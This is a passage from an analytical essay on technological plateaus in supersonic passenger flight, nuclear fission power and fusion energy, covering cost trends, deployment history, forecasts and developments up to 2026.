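NASA built the X-59, a research aircraft with a long thin nose, to find out how quiet a supersonic jet can be. Its shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump. It first flew in October 2025 and first passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026). Within days it reached the conditions planned for its noise tests, Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (16,800 metres) (Ryan, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*, 2026). By the end of October it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026).

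NASA still has to measure the X-59's sound, then fly it over towns and ask residents what they think. The FAA may therefore have to set its final standards before most of those results are available. The X-59 carries only a pilot, so it cannot show whether a quiet airliner would make money. Blake Scholl, Boom's founder and chief executive, told an aviation conference in June that the X-59 appears to get much louder when it strays even slightly from its ideal angle of flight. He has a competing method to sell, but NASA's noise measurements should show whether he is right.

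Scholl's method, "boomless cruise", works because sound travels more slowly in cold air, at about 295 metres a second at cruising altitude and 340 near the ground. An aircraft cruising at Mach 1.15 moves no faster than sound does at ground level, and its shock waves bend upwards before they reach the ground. The maximum speed without an audible boom varies with wind and temperature, and Aerospace America gives a range of Mach 1.1 to 1.3. The 1973 ban prohibits such flights even though nobody on the ground hears a boom, so Boom needs the new rules. Boomless cruise would save only an hour to an hour and a half of cruising time between New York and Los Angeles. Overture, Boom's planned airliner, would reach its full speed of Mach 1.7 only over water.

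Boom Supersonic's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) gives Overture 60 to 80 seats, a range of 7,871 km and an order book of 130 aircraft. According to its breakdown, American Airlines has put down a deposit on up to 20 of these and United has agreed to buy 15. The other 95 are only options, the kind of commitment that airlines dropped in 1973. Aerion, a rival with a large order book for a supersonic business jet, closed in 2021 because it could not raise the money to build one.

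Boom tested its ideas on the XB-1, a small demonstrator that passed Mach 1 in January 2025 and made 13 flights in all. The XB-1 used existing military engines, but no existing engine suits Overture, so Boom is developing its own, called Symphony. In July 2024 Boom Supersonic (2024) promised a working full-scale core, the high-pressure centre of the engine, within 18 months. The core first ran 28 months later, on 21 November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Boom still has to test it further, build complete engines around it and get them certified.

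In 2022 Boom Supersonic expected Overture to leave the factory in 2026 and fly in 2027. The company has kept its 2029 target for first deliveries, but United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that it would take longer, according to Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026). Concorde took almost seven years from first flight to passenger service, and Boeing's 787, a subsonic aircraft from an experienced manufacturer, took almost two.

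To pay for all this, Boom is selling a gas turbine with the same core to AI data centres. It has orders worth more than $1.25 billion, including 29 turbines for the data-centre developer Crusoe. Scholl says turbine profits will cover Overture's development and that Boom already has the money it needs. That is doubtful, because Boom had raised nearly $1 billion by December 2025 and has previously put Overture's development cost at about $6 billion. If the Crusoe turbines account for the whole order book, each sells for about $43 million. Boom plans to make 25 turbines in 2028 and 50 in 2029, which would bring in about $3.2 billion at that price. Even if all of that were profit, it would not fill the gap by 2029.

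The turbines could still keep Boom in business longer, and running them will show how the core holds up over thousands of hours. But Boom's finances now depend on AI companies continuing to build data centres, so a stall in AI scaling could also take away the money for supersonic flight.

### What would end the plateau

Supersonic passenger flight stopped because few travellers could afford a seat and too few aircraft were sold to fund the development of a better model. Removing the ban on supersonic flight over land only partly addresses the problem of low sales. The plateau would end only if enough people paid fares that covered the cost of the aircraft as well as the fuel.

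Boom says Overture's fares will be similar to today's business class. Flying at Mach 1.7 instead of Mach 2 helps a little, because Küchemann's rule allows a lift-to-drag ratio of 11 at that speed, but subsonic aircraft have improved much more since the first 747. In 2018, researchers at the ICCT, a clean-transport group, modelled an earlier, faster Boom design with 55 seats. In the best case, it would burn three times as much fuel per passenger as a new subsonic aircraft would per business-class passenger. Overture is slower and larger, which should reduce the difference, but Boom has not yet shown in flight by how much. Business travellers can also now sleep in flat beds and work online, so saving hours is worth less to them than it was in 1976.

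A plateau counts as over when the measure passes its old best, and a small fleet of Overtures could do that. If each aircraft made three flights a day, 350 days a year, with 70 seats three-quarters full, it would carry about 55,000 passengers a year. British Airways averaged about 93,000 a year on Concorde, and the two airlines that flew it together probably never carried more than 200,000, which four or five Overtures could beat. Boom would need to sell many more to repay $6 billion of development. Spread over the 35 aircraft that American and United have agreed to buy or put deposits on, that comes to $171 million each, before the cost of building them.

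## Nuclear fission power

A fission reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. The fuel is cheap, and most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, including the interest that accumulates before the plant earns anything. Reactors first supplied power grids in the mid-1950s. Unlike supersonic airliners, they became a large industry, and more than 400 operate today, though governments and utilities had expected several times as many.

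### Growth, plateau and the early forecasts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, records when builders first pour concrete for a reactor and when they connect the reactor to the grid. The table gives capacity in gigawatts (GW), and a large reactor supplies about 1 GW. The shares of world electricity are approximate.

| Period | Construction starts | Capacity at end of period | Share of world electricity at end of period |
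|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 139 | 14 GW | 1% |
| 1970s | 305 | 118 GW | 8% |
| 1980s | 136 | 312 GW | 17% |
| 1990s | 29 | 347 GW | 17% |
| 2000s | 54 | 371 GW | 13% |
| 2010s | 65 | 392 GW | 10% |
| 2020–2024 | 38 | 397 GW | 9% |

The last row uses data from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). It includes about 20 GW of idle reactors in Japan and India, which earlier rows also count as capacity. Construction starts peaked at 43 in 1976, but reactors take years to build, so capacity kept rising quickly until the late 1980s. From 1989 to 2024 it grew by only 0.7% a year.

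Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has been below that for roughly thirty years, so this deployment plateau has lasted. Meanwhile, operators have become better at running their reactors. American reactors produced 40% more electricity in 2019 than in 1990 from almost the same capacity, mainly because they spent less time shut down.

The plateau in nuclear output was temporary. World nuclear generation peaked in 2006, fell after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Nuclear power's share of generation is the better measure of whether it fulfilled its backers' hopes, because they expected it to displace coal and oil.

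Those hopes were very high. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the United States would have 825 to 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had only 96 GW. In the mid-1970s the IAEA expected the world to have 400 reactors and nearly 250 GW by 1980, but the actual figures were 245 reactors and 133 GW. In 1980, four years after construction starts had peaked, the IAEA still estimated that world capacity would be 1,030 to 1,650 GW in 2000, when it turned out to be 350 GW.

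### Four national histories

The world totals combine very different national programmes.

| Country | Reactors, 1990 | Reactors, 2019 | Capacity, 1990 | Capacity, 2019 | Share of electricity, 1990 | Share of electricity, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 108 | 96 | 96 GW | 98 GW | 21% | 20% |
| France | 56 | 58 | 56 GW | 63 GW | 75% | 71% |
| South Korea | 9 | 24 | 7 GW | 23 GW | 49% | 26% |
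| China | 0 | 48 | 0 | 46 GW | 0 | 5% |

The United States built the largest fleet and then stopped. France standardised on one American design, connected three-quarters of its eventual capacity to the grid in the 1980s and then had more power stations than it needed. South Korea kept building at a steady pace, but its electricity use grew even faster. China started late and now builds more reactors than the rest of the world combined. Over the past twenty years it has gained about 50 reactors while other countries have together lost about 50, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, an article by opponents of nuclear power.

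China has escaped the plateau in reactor construction, but nuclear power still supplies only about 5% of its electricity. In 2025 the country connected one new reactor, while in eleven months of that year it installed an estimated 275 GW of solar panels. A gigawatt of solar produces perhaps a sixth as much electricity as a gigawatt of nuclear, but those panels should still generate roughly forty times as much as the reactor.

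### How a learning rate can be negative

Most manufactured goods become cheaper as companies make more of them. The usual model is

cost per unit = a × x^(−b)

where x is the total produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b describes how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts cost by a fifth, the learning rate is 20%. If cost rises with each doubling, b is negative and so is the learning rate.

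The learning rate can be negative even when builders learn from experience, because the formula counts every change in cost as an effect of experience, including changes caused by wages, rules and design. Suppose experience cuts the cost of a given reactor design by 10% during one doubling, but over the same period engineers adopt a more complicated design that costs 40% more. Cost is then multiplied by 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, which is a learning rate of −26%.

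France is the best-known example. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, had only annual totals for France's construction spending, not costs for individual reactors. He assumed that spending on each reactor peaked midway through construction, used this to work out how much capacity was in effect built each year, and divided the annual spending by that capacity. The resulting cost per kilowatt, in 1998 francs, rose from about 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors, an increase by a factor of about 3.5. Under 24 combinations of data and assumptions, the factor ranged from 3 to 4.2.

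French capacity doubled about three and a half times between the completion of the first six reactors and the last of the 58. A 3.5-fold increase in cost therefore implies that cost rose roughly 43% with each doubling, a learning rate of −43%. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), is subtitled "A case of negative learning by doing".

Grubler attributed the rise in cost mainly to design changes. France increased reactor size from 900 megawatts to 1,300 and then 1,500, replaced American components with French ones and finished with an entirely new design. Average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 for the last four. The new designs were safer, but he judged that safety was not the main reason for them and probably explained little of the cost.

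In 2012, France's national audit office published construction costs for each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used these data to show that earlier studies had overstated the increase. On the auditors' figures, cost per kilowatt less than doubled, which implies a learning rate no worse than about −22%. Costs also fell as builders repeated the same size and type of reactor, but the state utility kept switching to new designs.

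### The dispute over international costs

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the overnight costs, which exclude interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. American costs nearly tripled among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and then rose further. French costs rose by 50 to 100% over two decades, while South Korean costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

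Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. Its *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls "intrinsic negative learning" an extraordinary claim, since people rarely get worse at complex tasks by repeating them.

In 2017, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that overnight cost, which excludes interest, understates the expense of slow construction, that early demonstration reactors distort the trend, and that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures. The first objection matters a great deal for nuclear plants. If a company borrows at 7% and spends the same amount each year, interest adds about 15% to the cost of a five-year project and 38% to that of a ten-year one. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied that overnight cost is the right measure for comparing construction itself, because interest rates differ between countries and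 decades for reasons unrelated to reactors. They also defended including every reactor instead of choosing a starting point.

Both sides are partly right. Overnight cost is suitable for testing whether builders learned, but total cost determines whether a utility orders another plant. The doubts about South Korea are more damaging, because it is the main example of costs falling over a long programme. But even without South Korea, rising costs are not inevitable, since French builders' costs fell whenever they repeated a design.

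### What raised American costs

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants by component and task. It finds that later plants of a given design usually cost more than the first. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs such as engineering and supervision, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick concrete shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers installed materials as much as thirteen times more slowly than the industry's estimates assumed.

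These results weaken the view that regulation explains nearly everything, but they don't rule it out. Supervisors and engineers spend much of their time proving that work meets the rules, so some soft costs come from regulation. Poor planning, however, can leave crews waiting at a site whatever the rules require.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a research group that uses the history of technology to think about AI, gives a strong version of the regulatory explanation. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The case study attributes this to increasingly strict rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), especially rules that changed during construction. For example, a builder who has already poured concrete around a pipe may have to break up the concrete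 if the pipe requirements change.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds two reasons such a slowdown could last. Regulators take the blame if they approve a dangerous plant but get little credit for approving a good one, so they have reason to be cautious. And when companies build fewer plants, they have fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper, which discourages new orders.

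South Korea supports this account in one respect. It built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost using closely related technology, so the high American costs are not a physical necessity. But South Korea also had a state-owned utility that ordered reactors continuously, used the same suppliers and repeated its designs. Any of these could explain the low costs just as well as lighter regulation. A 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts also suggests that weak quality control may have made some of the savings possible. More recently, South Korean construction has slowed. According to the IAEA, the median construction time was 56 months for reactors connected to the grid from 2011 to 2015 and 124 months for the two connected from 2021 to 2024.

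The regulatory explanation fits France less well. France had stable rules, a single national utility and protesters who could not stop construction, yet its costs still rose. They rose much less than in the United States, so unstable regulation probably explains a good part of the extra American increase, but not why reactors are generally hard to make cheaper.

AI Impacts also estimated the effect of lower construction costs, which make up about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. If American plants cost $150 per megawatt-hour, cutting construction costs to the South Korean level would reduce that to $60 ($30 for everything else, plus a quarter of the $120 for construction). That would be cheaper than most coal power, but gas power cost $40 to $70. Even with the regulatory problem solved, American utilities would have had little financial reason to choose nuclear power over gas.

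### Why the slump began and why it lasted

Reactor construction collapsed before solar and wind power became cheap, and the decline began before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. American utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973 but only 4 in 1975, four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Worldwide, construction starts fell by almost half between their 1976 peak and 1978, and were down to about three a year in the 1990s, when solar and wind were still expensive. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*, from a university research project, lists the 1986 Chernobyl accident, rising costs, new regulation, cheaper solar and wind power and disputes over waste as causes of the collapse. The timing rules out solar and wind, and it means the accidents can't explain how the decline began.

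Slower growth in electricity demand fits the timing better. American demand had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years, but growth fell to less than half that rate after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities that had ordered plants for the old trend no longer needed them and cancelled many. French planners made a similar mistake. In 1973 they forecast that the country would use 750 TWh of electricity in 2000, but it used only 430. The government kept ordering reactors for several years anyway and ended up with too many.

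Demand doesn't explain the world trend after 1990, though. Electricity use more than doubled, mostly in Asia, and coal met much of the growth because coal plants were cheaper and quicker to build. In the United States and Europe, efficient gas plants took most of the market in the 1990s. American companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors in the late 2000s, but shale drilling then made gas much cheaper and they dropped most of the projects.

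Accidents and opposition mattered most where governments closed working plants. Italy shut its last reactors by 1990 after a referendum. Germany, whose reactors produced about 160 TWh in 2000, shut its last in 2023. Japan's reactors produced about 215 TWh less in 2019 than in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident. Together these losses equal a little over 1% of the world's electricity today, whereas nuclear power's share has fallen by about eight percentage points. Opposition also stopped some reactors from being built, but nobody can count those reliably.

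The share fell mostly because countries built too few new reactors. Holding it at 17% would have taken roughly 330 GW more than exists now, or about eleven large reactors a year for thirty years. In the 1970s, construction began on almost three times as many each year. But by the 1990s, many countries no longer had enough orders to keep specialist factories and construction teams together. Weak demand probably started the slump, and high costs, competition from gas and the loss of experienced builders then prolonged it.

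### Restarting at Vogtle

The Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how expensive it is to resume building reactors after a long gap. It already had two reactors from the 1980s. In 2013 Georgia Power and its partners began building two more, the first reactors started in the United States since the 1970s to be completed. They chose the AP1000, a new design from Westinghouse.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
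| Total cost, including financing | About $14 billion | About $35 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $6,300 | About $15,700 |
| First new reactor in service | 2016 | July 2023 |
| Second new reactor in service | 2017 | April 2024 |

Construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design. Westinghouse planned to save time by having factories make large sections of the plant, but a factory in Louisiana delivered sections late and with defects that crews had to repair on site. Few of the workers or managers had built a reactor before. Westinghouse had agreed to cover much of any cost overrun, and the losses helped push it into bankruptcy in March 2017. A sister company of Georgia Power then took over the project and hired the engineering firm Bechtel to run construction. The pandemic caused further delays, and electricians had to redo faulty cabling.

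Two utilities in South Carolina had begun another pair of AP1000s at almost the same time. They gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

The problem was partly lost skills and partly a new design. China had experienced builders, yet its first AP1000 took nine years from first concrete in 2009 to grid connection in 2018. China then ordered more and is now building several reactors of its own version. Zhangzhou 2, which uses another standard Chinese design, took 62 months, compared with 124 for the second new reactor at Vogtle.

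Vogtle also tests the regulatory explanation. After the troubles of the 1970s, the United States created a combined licence, which settles most design questions before construction starts and is meant to prevent costly changes later. Vogtle received the first one in 2012, but its budget still more than doubled. The project needed many licence amendments, partly because the design was incomplete, but regulators did not cause the defective factory work or the poor management.

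### The revival in 2025 and 2026

The United States is now trying to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to work more efficiently and cut some of its fees. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of 400 GW of American nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times today's. Faster decisions will help companies with new designs most, but will help less with problems like those that delayed Vogtle, most of which arose after it was licensed.

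TerraPower, a company co-founded by Bill Gates, has since obtained an NRC permit to build a 345-megawatt reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor will use liquid sodium instead of water to carry heat away from the core. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate it and doesn't expect to supply power before the 2030s.

Restarting closed plants is quicker because most of the equipment already exists:

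- Palisades in Michigan closed in 2022. In August 2025 the NRC cleared its owner, Holtec, to load fuel again.
- The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019. Constellation Energy plans to reopen it in 2027 and has agreed to sell Microsoft its output for 20 years.
- Duane Arnold in Iowa closed in 2020. NextEra Energy plans to reopen it by early 2029, with Google as the main customer.

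The three plants have a combined capacity of about 2.2 GW, almost the same as the two new reactors at Vogtle. Restarting them recovers lost capacity but does not rebuild the ability to construct new plants, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

Technology companies have signed much larger agreements to supply their data centres. Google has agreed to buy power from up to 500 MW of small reactors that Kairos Power hopes to build by 2035. Amazon has invested in X-energy and aims for 5 GW by 2039. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with TerraPower, Oklo and the power company Vistra covering up to 6.6 GW by 2035. Some deals are for existing plants, which keeps reactors open but adds little supply. Others depend on designs that have never run commercially. Like Boom's turbine orders, all the deals depend on AI companies continuing to need the power.

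Of the eleven reactors begun in 2025, nine were in China and two in Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports that 94% of reactors begun over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. By September 2026 China had 64 working reactors and was building another 37 with a combined capacity of about 42 GW, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. Worldwide, operators connected three reactors to the grid in 2025 and permanently closed seven, but total capacity barely changed because the new ones were larger.

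Governments' targets add up to 1,457 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, more than three times today's. But 559 GW of that has no identified project behind it, and the World Nuclear Association calculates that construction starts would have to reach about six times their current rate by the mid-2030s. If countries met every target and ran the reactors as intensively as they do now, nuclear plants would generate about 10,700 TWh in 2050. If world electricity use, now about 30,000 TWh a year, grew by 3% a year, that would be about 17% of the total, the same share as in the mid-1990s.

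## Fusion energy

Most planned fusion power plants would join the nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make helium and a fast neutron. This fuel yields several times as much energy per kilogram as uranium, and researchers have tried to generate power from it since the early 1950s. Nobody has yet built a fusion machine that produces more electricity than it uses. This could mean that progress stopped or that the goal was always far off.

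### Temperature, density and confinement time

Nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. Useful reaction rates require temperatures above 100 million degrees, at which the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Physicists measure plasma temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. The plasma also has to be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and it has to hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it. How well it holds heat is measured by the energy confinement time, which is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which heat leaks out.

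In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how these three quantities determine the energy a plasma returns. With density n, temperature T and confinement time τ, and at temperatures of roughly 10 to 20 keV:

- fusion power is proportional to n²T²
- heat loss is proportional to nT/τ
- fusion power divided by heat loss is therefore proportional to nTτ

Physicists call nTτ the triple product. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) calculated the values that a uniform deuterium-tritium plasma needs at 14 keV. At 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³, fusion power equals the heating power the plasma absorbs. At 2.9 × 10²¹, the plasma ignites, meaning it stays hot without outside heating. Physicists call the conditions for ignition the Lawson criterion. Ignition takes about six times as much because the neutrons escape, leaving only the helium, which carries a fifth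 of the energy, to heat the plasma.

A fusion machine can make up for low density with long confinement, but not for the wrong temperature. The two leading methods work at opposite extremes of density. A tokamak holds a thin plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field for seconds or longer. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can. This fills the can with X-rays, which crush a fuel capsule. The fuel becomes more than a hundred billion times denser than a tokamak's plasma but burns for less than a billionth of a second.

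### Energy gain in the fuel and at the wall plug

"Gain" is fusion energy divided by the energy put in, so it depends on where the input is measured. On 5 December 2022, NIF became the first machine to produce more fusion energy than it delivered to the fuel's container. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. Kritcher (2023), a physicist who led the experiment's design, put the electricity used at more than 300 to 400 MJ.

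| Measure | Energy in | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain (energy the fuel absorbed) | about 0.018 MJ | about 170 |
| Scientific gain (laser light delivered) | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 |
| Wall-plug gain (electricity drawn) | 300–400 MJ | about 0.01 |

The first row assumes that the fuel absorbed 0.9% of the laser light, which Wurzel and Hsu give as typical for this method. Even the last row overstates the result, because a steam turbine would turn only about 40% of the fusion heat into electricity.

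NIF's builders did not try to make its laser efficient. A power plant would need a better one, and for any type of plant Wurzel and Hsu give this formula:

electricity sold ÷ electricity fed back = 0.4 × η × (Q + 1) − 1

Here η is the efficiency of the heating system and Q is the scientific gain. A tokamak with η of 0.7 would power itself at a gain of 2.6, and a laser plant with η of 0.1 would do so at a gain of 24. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a tokamak needs a gain of at least 20, and a laser plant at least 100, to have enough power left to sell.

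### The record from 1969 to 2025

Wurzel and Hsu also compiled experimental results since the 1950s. The table draws on their update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), and gives triple products in units of 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³. In these units, break-even in the fuel requires a triple product of 460, and ignition requires 2,900.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
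| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.02 |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 1.3 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, MIT | 24 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 120 |
| 1991 | JET, England | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR, Princeton | 790 |
| 2016 | Alcator C-Mod, MIT | 74 |
| 2021 | JET, England | 220 |

The record rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years, faster than Moore's law, but it has not risen since. TFTR set it at a temperature of 43 keV, far above the optimum, so that shot had a scientific gain of only 0.16. The highest gain in any tokamak is 0.63, which JET, the Joint European Torus, reached in October 1997 with about 16 megawatts of fusion power.

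The record stayed flat partly because hardly anyone tried to beat it. TFTR closed in 1997, and no tokamak ran another full campaign with tritium until JET did in 2021. By then JET's operators wanted long, steady pulses like those planned for its successor, so they didn't aim for a higher gain. They did raise the energy released in one pulse from 22 MJ in 1997 to 69 MJ in 2023, at a gain of 0.37.

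NIF improved much later and much faster. Its gain was about 0.01 in 2013, 0.69 in August 2021 and 1.5 in December 2022. The best shot so far, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes this result to a better-made target and better laser delivery. If the laser drew as much electricity as in 2022, the shot's wall-plug gain was 0.02 to 0.03.

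### Whether fusion plateaued or was always far away

In tokamaks, the triple product has been flat for almost 32 years and gain for 29, so both plateaus count as lasting. If other fusion methods are included, the gain plateau was temporary. It ended after just under 24 years, when NIF passed JET's gain in August 2021, a little over a year before it would have counted as lasting.

But a laser plant needs about five times the gain of a tokamak plant. JET reached about 3% of the gain a tokamak plant would need, and NIF did not match that share of a laser plant's requirement until April 2025, when it reached 4%. Measured by the share of the required gain achieved, the plateau lasted 27 years. That seems the fairest figure, and by it fusion's plateau only narrowly counts as lasting.

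The same percentages show that fusion was always far from its goal. Someone extending the trend in the triple product in 1995 would have expected the conditions for a gain of 10 in about 2000. Even then, most of a power plant would still have had to be invented, including ways to make tritium from lithium inside the plant, materials that survive years of neutron bombardment and a machine that can run for months at a time. Wurzel and Hsu warn that gain is only one of several equally important requirements, alongside cost and public acceptance. The triple product showed fast progress on the physics of hot plasmas, which many people took for progress towards cheap electricity.

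### Predicted dates

Forecasts for fusion have nearly all been too early.

| Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, president of a UN conference on atomic energy: controlled fusion energy within 20 years | In 1974 the best tokamak was about 350 times short of break-even |
| 1960s | John Nuckolls, Livermore: about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough | NIF needed 2 million joules in 2022 |
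| 1980 | US Congress, in a law on fusion: a demonstration plant around 2000 | Nobody has built one |
| 2006 | Members of ITER, an international tokamak: first plasma in 2016 | Now planned for 2034 |
| About 2020 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems: its SPARC tokamak running in 2025 | Now planned for 2027 |

Bhabha had almost no evidence to work from. Britain's ZETA, a leading machine of 1957, was about 500,000 times short of break-even. Nuckolls had a theory, but he was working with a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, according to Kim Budil, Livermore's current director, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). In three dimensions, small flaws grow as the capsule collapses and spoil the compression.

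The ITER forecast is harder to excuse because it was for building a machine that had already been designed. In 2006, first plasma was expected in ten years, but twenty years later it is still expected to be eight years away.

### The 1976 plan and the funding explanation

Many fusion researchers blame the missed dates on a lack of money, and they often cite a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976. Its planners estimated when a demonstration plant could start under different budgets. The plant could start in 1990 with the greatest effort they thought the country could usefully make, or in 1993, 1998 or 2005 under three smaller programmes. If funding stayed at about its existing level, they thought the plant might never be built.

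Actual spending followed the last path and then fell below it. The US budget for magnetic fusion peaked in nominal terms at about $470 million in 1984 and was around $230 million in 1997, a fall of about two-thirds after inflation. Oil had become cheap again, and Congress lost interest in replacing it.

The outcome matches the forecast for the lowest budget, but it would also match if the planners had underestimated the physics. The higher budgets were never tried. There are good reasons to doubt that they would have produced a plant on time:

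- Around 1980, experimenters found that tokamaks lose heat faster as the heating power rises. In 1982 a German team discovered a way of running them that roughly doubles the confinement time, and ITER's design depends on it. A plant due in 1990 would have needed a fixed design before anyone had absorbed either result.
- Europe and Japan kept large programmes going through the 1980s and 1990s, and neither built a plant.
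- NIF had its money and its machine. Workers finished it in 2009, and its first ignition campaign ended in failure in 2012. Gain then rose about 150-fold by December 2022 with only slightly more laser energy, as physicists learned to make better targets and shape the laser pulse.

Lack of money explains the plateau in tokamak performance better than it explains the lack of a commercial fusion plant. Governments approved JET, TFTR and Japan's JT-60 in the 1970s, when the oil crisis had made them willing to spend, and those machines set the records of the 1990s. The records stopped when governments stopped paying for bigger machines. With more money, a successor to JET could probably have passed a gain of 1 long before now, but a commercial plant by 1990 or even 2005 was much less likely.

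### ITER and the size of each step

The main alternative to the funding explanation is that tokamaks had to become so large that each step took decades. Heat takes longer to escape from a wider plasma. Confinement time was 3 thousandths of a second in T-3 and half a second in JET's record shot, and it should be 3.7 seconds in ITER, which is about twice as wide as JET. Small machines can be rebuilt in a year or two, while a mistake in a very large one can cause a decade's delay.

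In 1985, the American and Soviet leaders agreed to pursue the project that became ITER. Engineers finished a first design in 1998, but it would have cost too much to build, and they replaced it with a smaller one in 2001. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in southern France in 2006, when the estimated construction cost was about €5 billion. The cost is now above €20 billion, though nobody can give an exact total because the members supply most of the parts instead of paying cash. Under the schedule adopted in 2024, ITER will start research in 2034 and use tritium from 2039, 54 years after the original agreement.

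Politics, as well as size, contributed to this. The members spent years arguing over the site, and they divided the manufacturing so that each country's industry would learn from it. Sections of the vacuum vessel made on different continents did not fit together properly, and crews had to repair them. A single owner could have built the same machine faster. But a machine costing €20 billion almost has to be international, so its size indirectly caused much of the politics.

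Assembly has recently gone well. On 25 and 26 November 2026, a crane lowered the seventh of the reactor core's nine sections between two others, with less than 5 cm to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by mid-2027. In July, the work was almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), but that schedule dates from 2024 and had already delayed the start of research by years. Twelve robots must next weld the nine sections into one vessel without warping it, according to Hochwarth's *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (2026).

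NIF's next step is also slow. The laboratory has cut the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes worn optics. A planned upgrade to 2.6 MJ could produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of about 12. In a presentation to NIF's users, Brunton (2026) gave 2032 as the starting date, conditional on funding.

### New magnets and private money

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, is trying to make tokamaks smaller by using stronger magnets. The plasma pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field's strength, and the fusion power produced per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field's strength. Newer superconducting tape can carry large currents in much stronger fields than ITER's magnets can withstand. The company's SPARC tokamak should have a field of about 12 teslas at the centre of the plasma, compared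 with 5.3 in ITER.

Wurzel and Hsu project that this would bring SPARC's triple product close to ITER's, at 6.2 × 10²¹ compared with 7.4 × 10²¹, though SPARC is less than a third as wide. At the same temperature, SPARC's plasma would be four times as dense as ITER's and hold its heat for about a fifth as long. These are the best results the designs allow, and SPARC's stated goal is a fuel gain of only 2.

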